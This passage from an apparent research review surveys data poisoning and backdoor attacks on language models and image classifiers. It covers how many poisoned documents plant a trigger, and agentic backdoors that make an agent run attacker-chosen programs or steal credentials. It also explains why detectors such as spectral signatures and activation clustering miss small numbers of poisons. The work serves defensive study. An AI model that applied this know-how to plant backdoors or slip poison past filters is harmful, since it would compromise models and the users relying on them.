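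Feldman and Zhang also started with a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on random subsets of the data. In this test, 38 images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which learn to give a memorised image a representation close to those of other images in its class. Training a network on a poisoned dataset may therefore make some poisons look more typical to a detector that compares the network's representations.

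### Room for a second rule

The long-tail theory explains why a good learner fits rare examples. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a learner can fit poisoned examples without making mistakes on clean ones. They study binary classifiers and a learner that picks the one with the fewest training errors. The attacker adds a trigger that does not change an input's true class, then gives the altered samples the wrong label.

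Whether a backdoor attack can work depends on memorisation capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the available classifiers can assign any combination of labels while still labelling clean data correctly. For example, suppose the clean data lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and the classifier is a flat boundary that cuts across it. The boundary can tilt around the line where it meets the sheet without changing any prediction on clean data. Tilting it changes the labels of points above and below the sheet, so an attacker can use a trigger that moves samples off the sheet.

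If the memorisation capacity is zero, no backdoor of this kind can succeed. A successfully backdoored classifier would agree with the true classifier on clean data but give triggered inputs the attacker's label instead of the correct one. The triggered inputs could then carry either label without changing the clean predictions, so the capacity would be at least one. Manoj and Blum give an example with zero capacity, in which the clean data fill a solid region and the classifiers are flat boundaries through a fixed point. Any tilt of the boundary mislabels some clean data, so enough clean samples will hold it in place. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even when clean data fill the whole space.

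When there is spare capacity, the number of poisons that guarantees success is of the order of

(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the attack's permitted failure rate, δ is the chance that the whole attempt fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of clean samples does not appear in the formula, so the poisoning rate can be as small as one likes. However, the formula does not explain why a few hundred poisons are enough for a large language model. The VC dimension of a network with billions of weights is typically in the billions or higher, which makes the guaranteed number enormous.

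The learner in this theory fits every training example. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) instead analyses a very small network that minimises its average error on normally distributed data. If the network can only reweight fixed features, the trigger strength needed for an attack scales as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of one class. If it can also learn a new feature, the strength needed scales as π^(−1/4). When π falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first network but only ten times stronger in the second. Accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to π², so testing on clean data reveals almost nothing about the attack.

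Even so, this model does not explain why larger datasets should favour the attacker. If clean data grow 10,000-fold around 250 poisons, the smallest shift that the variance method can detect also rises tenfold, from 6.4σ to 64σ in the earlier example. Real language models do better than this small network, since Souly and colleagues left the trigger unchanged as the clean data grew and the models still learned it.

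#### When filtering and robust training are equivalent

Manoj and Blum also compare two defences. Robust training aims for a classifier that stays correct when an attacker adds any permitted trigger to an input. Filtering removes enough poisons for robust training on the remaining data to succeed. They prove that an algorithm for either task can be converted into an algorithm for the other. The conversion from filtering to robust training is proven for data that is up to a third poisoned. The conversion from robust training to filtering is proven for up to a sixth, and it requires a training method that tolerates twice the actual share of poisons.

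The assumptions behind this equivalence look demanding for web text, although Huang and colleagues, in their work on captioned images, cite it as holding "under mild assumptions". The learner must know the full set of triggers an attacker might use, there must be enough clean data, and the class of robust classifiers must not be too complex. Finding the best robust classifier may also take an impractical amount of computation.

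At very low poisoning rates, the equivalence does not help anyone find poisons. By definition, filtering only has to produce a dataset on which robust training reaches a small permitted error. If the share of poisons is below that error, the unfiltered dataset already qualifies, because the true classifier is wrong only on the poisons. The test Manoj and Blum propose for detecting whether a dataset contains poison has the same problem. The defender checks whether robust training leaves an unusually high error on the training data. In their MNIST trial, this error rose with the share of poisoned images, but one poison in four million samples can raise it by at most one in four million.

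### What language models can repeat word for word

Much of the research on memorisation in language models measures verbatim recall, in which a model given the opening of a training passage reproduces the rest word for word. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that recall rises more than proportionally with the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and that models rarely memorise passages that appear only a few times.

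To separate the effect of repetition from other causes, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training text, choosing at random whether each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise text. With 100 billion tokens and 16 copies of a biography, the larger model filled in missing personal details with nearly 100 percent accuracy when the prompt supplied most of the others. The number of copies needed also depended on how memorisation was measured. The same model assigned a measurably higher probability to a Wikipedia passage after four copies, but its ability to continue the passage exactly began to improve only at 16.

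In the same experiment, recall weakened with dilution. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. Timing also had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. Inserting them only in the last quarter made them easier to extract than spreading them throughout training.

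Recent studies confirm that larger models memorise more of their training text. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that the share of text memorised rises by roughly the same amount each time model size grows by a given factor. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds that larger versions of Llama 2, Meta's language model, reproduce more passages from books and assign a much higher probability to those that smaller versions could already reproduce. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long, nearly exact stretches of the first Harry Potter book from commercial models, though many copies and quotations of that book are online.

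Deep networks can learn from examples they see only a few times partly because larger networks learn faster from each repetition. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained networks on 100,000 random strings of 100 zeros and ones, which have no structure to exploit. Larger networks needed fewer repetitions, and all of them got faster with practice. When new strings replaced the old ones halfway through training, accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much more quickly than it had first risen. A network with 57 million parameters learned some of the new strings after seeing them once.

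Models also sometimes memorise ordinary text that appears only once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 outputs in which the model Comma, without any cue, copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data. In half of them, the longest copied passage occurred only once in the data. This is compatible with the survey's finding that models rarely memorise such text. Unique passages vastly outnumber repeated ones, so they can account for many of the copies even if each is very unlikely to be copied. A passage that occurs once may also resemble others in the data, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes evidence that models piece together memories from similar but not identical passages.

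### Learning a rule from many documents

A model has to store what is peculiar to a document to recall it, but it acquires a backdoor by learning what the poisoned documents have in common. Souly and colleagues followed the trigger with different random text in each document, so there was no single passage to memorise, and they tested the trigger after openings that the model had not seen in training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Similar-looking phrases did not cause the switch, so the model had learned a fairly exact rule.

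The leave-one-out definition of memorisation does not capture this kind of learning. If a developer removes one of 250 poisoned documents, the model still learns the trigger from the other 249, and its prediction on the removed document barely changes. Each poisoned document therefore has a memorisation score near zero, even though the group has a large effect. Ranking training samples by memorisation would highlight isolated unusual samples and could miss the poisoned ones entirely.

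Models do not always learn the rule that a group of examples shares. Wei and colleagues found that inserting test questions into the training data raised a model's score on those questions, sometimes after a single copy, but mostly did not improve its answers to other questions from the same test. Complex triggers are also harder to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) trained models on triggers that required up to ten separate phrases to appear together. With nine phrases, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 samples, and with ten, most runs failed. A defender with labelled examples needed about as many samples as the attacker to learn the same rule, and the defender of a web corpus has no such labels.

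Clean examples can even help hide the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors in 161 runs of a small language model, found that harmless examples keep the behaviour tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumber the harmless ones, the model starts to misbehave without the trigger, so the backdoor is no longer hidden.

### Why a trigger can be easier to learn than a fact

Language models often learn little about subjects that are rare in their training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites evidence that models answer factual questions better when the people or things involved appear more often in that data. Yet 250 documents can install a backdoor in a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

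However, 250 documents is many more than the 16 copies of a biography that were enough for near-perfect completion in *Hubble*. Accuracy also depends heavily on how a test asks for a fact, and it fell sharply when Wei and colleagues gave the model only a person's name. A trigger is easier for the model to respond to because it appears at test time in the same form as in training.

Another possible explanation is that when a trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, no clean document teaches the model to continue it normally. A fact about an obscure chemist, by contrast, uses ordinary words such as "born" and "university", which appear in millions of other documents with other continuations. Manoj and Blum's theorem describes the trigger case mathematically, with a trigger that uses features the clean data leave unused.

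Two findings suggest that the absence of contradiction only partly explains why networks learn from rare examples. Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned models on clean text and saw the language-switching backdoor slowly weaken, although nothing in that text contradicted it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on mixtures of tasks that shared no features, so the common tasks could not contradict the rare ones. Narrow networks picked up a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed, because those tasks had taken over their limited capacity. Wider networks had capacity to spare, so they retained what they had learned and built on it the next time the task appeared. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters behaved similarly, and only the larger ones learned tasks that were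 both infrequent and complex.

In the mathematical version of this experiment, a network keeps a feature if the feature's frequency multiplied by the amount it reduces error is large enough compared with other features. This suggests that the gibberish backdoor has a further advantage, because each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 random tokens, and a model that recognises the trigger can lower its error on nearly all of them by no longer assigning high probability to sensible text. A birth date affects only a few tokens. The formula also implies that a network of fixed size should eventually fail to learn the backdoor if the clean data keep growing and the number of poisons does not. Souly and colleagues saw little change when they varied the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size, but that is a narrow range.

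Storage space is unlikely to be the limit. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds for a 13-billion-parameter model, it can store about 47 billion bits. Storing all 420,000 poisoned tokens exactly, at 18 bits each, would take less than 0.02 percent of that, and storing only the rule would take much less.

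Researchers could test the competition explanation by planting the same behaviour with two triggers, one that never appears in clean text and one that appears there with normal continuations. If competition from clean text matters, the second trigger should need more poisoned samples, and that number should rise with the amount of clean text containing the trigger.

### Why differential privacy does not protect against groups

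Differential privacy limits how much any one training sample can affect the resulting model. In its basic form, it requires that for any two datasets that differ in one sample, and any set of possible outcomes,

P(outcome with the sample) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it).

In differential privacy, a smaller value of the privacy parameter ε means stronger protection. Developers usually provide this protection by capping each sample's effect on training and adding random noise. Feldman notes that a model trained with ε around 1 cannot memorise individual labels. If the model would label an example correctly 10 percent of the time without training on it, training on it can raise this to at most 27 percent.

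The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of samples. Replacing *k* clean samples one at a time turns a clean dataset into one with *k* poisons. Each replacement can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, so *k* replacements can multiply it by up to e^(*k*ε). If ε is 1 and a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of showing the attacker's behaviour, *k* poisons could raise that chance to as much as e^*k* in a million.

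| Poisons | Largest possible multiplier | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 percent |
| 14 | 1.2 million | No limit |
| 250 | about 10¹⁰⁸ | No limit |

To keep the probability below 1 percent with 250 poisons, ε would have to be about 0.037. This would require much more noise than ordinary private training, which already lowers accuracy. In an experiment Feldman cites, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. The long-tail theory explains why, since a method that prevents a model from memorising single examples also prevents it from learning the rarest subpopulations.

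The formula gives an upper limit, so 250 poisons may fail against a private model, and the capping and noise may weaken them. A developer could also apply the guarantee to whole websites instead of single documents, counting all the pages from one site as one sample. That would restore the stronger limit if every poison came from the same site, but not if they came from many sites.

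## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

Research on memorisation explains how a small number of poisoned samples can change a model, but not how many an attack needs. Researchers measure this by planting poisoned samples in training data. Early studies mostly reported their results as poisoning rates, which suggests that an attacker needs ten times as many samples for a corpus ten times as large. Testing this requires changing the amount of clean data, because using fewer poisoned samples in a corpus of fixed size lowers both their count and their rate, and either could be the reason an attack stops working.

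### Early experiments

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained models to match images with captions, using 3 million captioned images from the web. When they poisoned 300 of these images, or 0.01 percent, a backdoor triggered by a small patch reached an attack success rate of 50 percent.

They then kept the 300 poisoned images and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million. To save computing time, they measured how much more similar the model's representations of two images became when both carried the patch. This effect barely changed, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6 to 0.01 percent. With only 75 poisoned images, the effect held steady in datasets of up to one million images but weakened at two and three million. Extra clean data could therefore dilute the attack, but only when there were few poisoned images.

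Carlini and Terzis also tried to change a model's answer for one chosen image, without any trigger. Three poisoned samples in a dataset of 3 million succeeded for 40 percent of the models, while 15 in a different dataset of 15 million images succeeded for 20 percent. If success depended only on the poisoning rate, which was the same in both cases, the two attacks should have succeeded equally often. If it depended only on the count, the attack with 15 samples should have succeeded more often. Neither explanation fits the results, though with 32 models per figure, some of the difference may be chance. The models were also trained on the data 30 times over, so these counts are hard to compare with those for language models trained on their text only once.

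In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then gave the models post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a helpful and harmless chatbot. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the original training tokens, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. Two were backdoors, one that made the model write gibberish and one that made it repeat its prompt. The third had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons of products or facts. The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive post-training.

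For the gibberish backdoor, Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate in steps from 0.1 to 0.0001 percent. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at rates of 0.001 percent and above. Every run used the same amount of training text, so the experiment could not show whether the attack needed a minimum rate or a minimum number of poisoned samples.

### The 250-document experiment

To separate the two, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter for each size, a rule of thumb called Chinchilla-optimal for making good use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight setups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents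 at random through the training data. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

To test the backdoor, the team gave each model the openings of 300 documents, with and without the trigger, and let it continue them. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations. If a language model assigns the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*).

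If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. Random tokens have a much higher perplexity than sensible text. Souly and colleagues count an attack as successful if the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, which is enough to noticeably degrade the text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the poisoned share of training tokens fell from 0.0035 percent for the smallest model to 0.00016 percent for the largest. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

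These counts fit the earlier results. The 100 poisoned documents that failed contain about 168,000 tokens, and the 250 that succeeded contain 420,000. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the lowest poisoning rate amounted to 100,000 poisoned tokens. The next rate amounted to a million, and the backdoor clearly survived. The apparent minimum rate may therefore have been a minimum amount of poisoned data.

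In the experiment, each model needed between 100 and 250 poisoned samples. The number could therefore differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5, while the amount of training text differed by a factor of 43. The number may not be exactly constant, but if it grows as a power of the dataset's size, it grows more slowly than the fourth root. A detector that looks for the direction of greatest variation would remain effective on larger datasets only if the number grew at least as fast as the square root.

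Model size is also confounded with the amount of training text, because the largest models had the most. Extra parameters may have strengthened the poison while extra clean text weakened it. Only the runs with half and twice the usual text changed the amount of text without changing model size. The combined effect is what matters to a developer who increases model size and data together.

### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

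Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, a less simple behaviour than writing gibberish. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, and resumed training from a published copy saved halfway through its original training. Poisoned samples made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data. At every rate, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far.

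They also poisoned copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end. All three learned the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, regardless of how much clean text they had been trained on. Four batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than 250. The model needed more poisoned samples when many shared a batch, and the team suspects that the number of updates to the model matters as well as the number of samples.

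Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data most widely in their fine-tuning experiments, in which they trained a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch languages, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty poisoned examples are 5 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 percent of the largest. The team fitted a curve to these results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. On that curve, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed for 80 percent success by only about a sixth, though the team warns that other formulas could fit similar data.

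The training settings made a bigger difference. Reducing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. A count measured under one set of training settings may therefore be wrong for another.

A further experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of harmless data, which varied a hundredfold. However, for every poisoned example, the training data also included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Because these contrasting examples increased along with the poisoned ones, the experiment does not show how many poisoned examples would be needed without them.

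### Whether the backdoor lasts

A backdoor matters less if later training removes it. Souly and colleagues did not apply realistic post-training to the models they had backdoored to produce gibberish. In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor faded under clean training at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, further training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

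They also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the attack success rate to close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5-turbo. The test favours the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does might not have suitable examples.

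Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived ordinary post-training, but their backdoor for harmful requests did not. This suggests that whether a backdoor persists depends on what post-training teaches. An attack may therefore need more poison to affect the finished model than to affect the pretrained one.

### More complex behaviours

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour through a complete training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that included poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The team counted a prompt as a success if the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts.

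At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 short documents, the backdoor in the largest model succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was a type of ordinary file path. It succeeded on only 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The success rates per attempt were 51 and 2 percent, respectively. Wording the poisoned documents in another style, at the same poisoning rate, lowered the file-path trigger's success from 92.7 to 3.2 percent of prompts.

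With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded in any of five runs, which covered both kinds of trigger. The results for the rare string show how irregular success was at low doses:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
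| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

If success depended only on the number of poisoned documents, the figures in each row would be similar. They differ, but each comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model at 0.1 percent ranged from 4 to 20 percent, so chance may account for much of the difference. The table is better evidence that some behaviours need more than 250 documents than it is for or against the claim that the number needed is constant.

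*SilentCall* gives clearer evidence on how many poisoned examples are needed for a similar behaviour, a hidden command that steals a user's credentials. Its fine-tuning runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 were nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck, and four runs with the same mixture ended with attack success rates from 23 to 99.7 percent. The number needed was again mostly independent of the poisoning rate, but it was roughly ten times the number that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages.

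Model size does not reliably predict success either. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were easier to poison at the same poisoning rate. *ToxScreen*, which covers models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, found no such pattern. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but not at 7 or 70 billion. Another that caused wrong classifications worked well at most sizes, including 70 billion, but succeeded only 2 to 15 percent of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

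### When clean data strengthen the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data makes an attack stronger, whereas the argument over count and rate usually assumes that clean data either weaken an attack or have no effect. In one experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that did not.

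Longer training did not explain the result, because training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, gave a success rate of at most 4 percent. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 examples, success peaked at 59 percent with 30 percent of them poisoned and fell to zero with all of them poisoned.

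The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training only on poisoned examples gives a model no basis for linking German to one rather than the other. Clean examples of the same task without the name make the name the distinguishing feature. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated examples weakened it. It also required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

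This result comes from fine-tuning at poisoning rates of several percent, far above those in web-scale training, so it does not show that a larger crawl always strengthens an attack. It still matters for audits, because an auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it may find nothing wrong with samples that would create a backdoor once mixed with the rest of the corpus.

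### When the rate still matters

For some kinds of harm, the rate does predict the outcome. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how far poison worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text. If ε is the poisoning rate and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their results approximately follow

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. They prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the best solution shifted smoothly as poison increased, so a tenfold drop in the rate would reduce the damage a hundredfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they explain by the heavy tails of the data. With any positive exponent, however, the damage shrinks towards zero as poison becomes rarer, so a few hundred documents in a huge corpus would barely affect general performance.

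The poisoning rate may also matter when an attack teaches a model false beliefs, but as a share of the documents on one subject. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added medical misinformation to training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation at a rate of 0.001 percent increased harmful completions by 4.8 percent and left scores on standard language benchmarks unchanged. A result at a single rate does not show whether the increase depended on the rate or on the number of false documents.

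False claims about a medical subject have less influence when the training data contains many correct ones. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while names of specific medicines were among the rarest. The same number of false documents would therefore make up a much larger share of the text about a rarely mentioned medicine. Even an enormous dataset may contain few samples about any one subject, which Shan and colleagues (2024), who developed the Nightshade attack on image generators, call concept sparsity. A poison that is rare in the whole corpus can therefore be common among the samples on its subject.

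Suppose 750 of a billion documents discuss a certain medicine accurately, and an attacker adds 250 false ones. The poisoned documents are one in four million of the whole corpus but one in four of those about the medicine. If the corpus grows tenfold and the accurate documents increase to 7,500, the poisoned share of documents about the medicine falls to about 3 percent, and the attacker may need to add more. A trigger phrase that never occurs in clean text appears only in poisoned documents, however large the corpus grows. This could explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for many backdoors but perhaps not for false beliefs. Researchers could test this explanation by varying only the amount of accurate text about the chosen subject.

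Concept sparsity can also help the defender. On the whole corpus, the detector with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate was right about once in 40,000 flags. Among the 1,000 documents about the medicine, it would flag about 248 poisons and eight clean documents, a precision of 97 percent. An auditor who does not know which subject was poisoned could sort the corpus by subject and look for groups with unusually many flags. A clean group of 1,000 documents should have about ten flags. Some harmless groups will have many more, for example because their pages share an odd format, and this method will not reveal poison spread across many subjects.

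### What a near-constant count means for detectors

As a corpus grows, the fraction an attacker must poison depends on how fast the required number of poisoned samples grows. The table extrapolates the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues to a corpus 100 times the size of their largest, under three assumptions about that growth. It treats all documents as the same length.

| Number of poisons needed | Poisoned documents | Clean documents per poison |
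|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 250 | 62 million |
| Grows as the fourth root of corpus size | 790 | 20 million |
| Grows in proportion to corpus size | 25,000 | 620,000 |

If an attack needs the same number of poisoned samples however large the corpus is, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 62 million for half of its flags to be correct. That is a hundred times lower than if the number of poisoned samples had to grow in proportion to the corpus. The false positive rate can be much higher for behaviours that need more poison. At the 0.1 percent poisoning rate that Hu and colleagues used for most of their experiments, a detector with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would be correct in about one of every eleven flags.

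The recall a filter needs depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker planted, though Hu and colleagues argue that it must be near-perfect. In the gibberish experiment, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a filter that removed 60 percent of 250 would probably have stopped it. To leave only 100, the filter would have to remove 96 percent of 2,500 documents or 99.6 percent of 25,000. An attacker who can reach many pages, for instance through the public discussion sections that Graf and colleagues studied, may be able to plant far more documents than the attack needs, though a larger group is also easier to detect.

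## Tests of detectors on labelled images

A few hundred poisoned samples were enough for several attacks on language models, and the best-known detectors have found similar numbers of poisons. But researchers tested most of these detectors on CIFAR-10, which has far less clean data than a web-scale training set. It contains 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000. With 250 poisons, a CIFAR-10 class has about 20 clean images per poison, while a billion documents have about four million clean documents per poison.

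### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues, whose lemma gives the shift that guarantees separation, built a detector on the same idea. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Group the training images by label and record the network's representation of each one, taken from a late layer.
3. In each class, subtract the average representation and find the direction in which the images vary most.
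4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class. If up to ε of a class may be poison, remove 1.5ε.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The network must first be trained on the poisoned data. The trigger is the only cue that a marked car should be classified as a cat, so the network learns to represent the trigger strongly. When Tran and colleagues applied the same steps to raw pixels, the poisoned images did not stand out.

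"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested a detector on training sets with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to one class. Each poisoned image came from another class and had a small mark and the wrong label. In the main series of tests, attack success rates before removal ranged from 74 to 99.9 percent. One round of removal left at most 57 of the 250 poisoned images, or 7 of the 500, and often none. After retraining, attack success rates were within one percentage point of those for a network trained on clean data. Even in the run that left 57 poisoned images, the rate fell from 74 to 2 percent.

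The algorithm removes images from every class because it does not determine which class is poisoned. With 250 poisons and a correct bound, it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At best, 250 of the 3,750 deleted images are poisons, a precision of about 7 percent. The algorithm would delete just as many images from a clean dataset, so the deletions are not a sign of an attack.

The method also worked on a more varied class, though one still far less varied than a web crawl. When the team merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", one round removed every poisoned image from that class in all eight runs.

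Tran and colleagues' measurements of two other classes indicate how many poisons the method needs. If each class held 500 poisons, as in their successful attacks on these classes, the shift was about 4σ in one and 5.6σ in the other, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean images in their most variable direction. The lemma guarantees success only from about 8σ at this poisoning rate, so the method succeeded at shifts well below that.

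With somewhat fewer poisons and the same shift, the method would have picked a natural direction of variation instead of the one the poisons create. A rough calculation from the same measurements suggests that it needed at least about 210 poisons in the first class and 70 in the other. In classes of a million images, it would need about 42,000 and 14,000.

These numbers grow in proportion to the size of the class. In the spiked covariance model, the number needed grew only as the square root of the size, because that model assumes that clean data vary equally in almost every direction. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the variation the poisons cause has to exceed the largest natural variation.

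### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for a separate group of samples in each class. They too train a network on the untrusted data and group the samples by label. They then record the activations (output values) of the network's last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per sample, and divide each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

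The method relies on the network using different features to assign the same label. The network classifies an ordinary speed-limit sign by its appearance, but it classifies a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the sticker on it. The activations should reflect this difference.

Because k-means always produces two clusters, the defender still has to decide whether either is poison. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

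- **Cluster size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in poisoned classes the smaller cluster closely matched the share of poison.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped.
- **Retraining without a cluster.** If the new network assigns most of the removed samples to a different class, they are probably poison. This worked best, but it requires another training run.

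The clustering itself was almost perfect in their tests. When poison made up 10 percent of each MNIST class, it sorted 99.97 percent of the images correctly, compared with 59 percent for clustering raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15 or 33 percent poison, or on film reviews with 10 percent. Chen and colleagues did not test the clustering with less than 10 percent poison. For the traffic signs, they could not install the backdoor at 10 percent or less.

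The way k-means works suggests that smaller shares would be a problem. The algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the squared distances within clusters. If the clean data are normally distributed, cutting them in half across their widest direction reduces the average squared distance by about 0.64σ². Separating a small share ε of poisons with a shift Δ reduces it by about εΔ². The algorithm therefore prefers to separate the poisons only if

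εΔ² > 0.64σ².

At a shift of 10σ, the poisons must make up at least 0.64 percent of the class. Rescaling the data changes the constant, but the required shift still grows as the poisons' share falls.

### SPECTRE and robust covariance

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods with fewer poisoned images and compared them with its own method. In the simplest attack, every poisoned image had one altered pixel. Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poisoned ones, all from the poisoned class. For activation clustering, the team also specified which cluster contained the larger share of poison, which is the hardest part to determine.

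| Poisons added to 5,000 clean images | Attack success with no defence | Found by spectral signatures | Found by activation clustering | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With 125 poisons, spectral signatures found none, although deleting the same number of images at random would have removed four or five. The method had scored images along a direction of natural variation, and the poisons presumably lay near the middle of that direction, where scores are low. After it deleted only clean images, the attack success rate rose from 63 to 83 percent. With 250 poisons, spectral signatures also did worse than in Tran and colleagues' own tests, which used other marks and pairs of classes.

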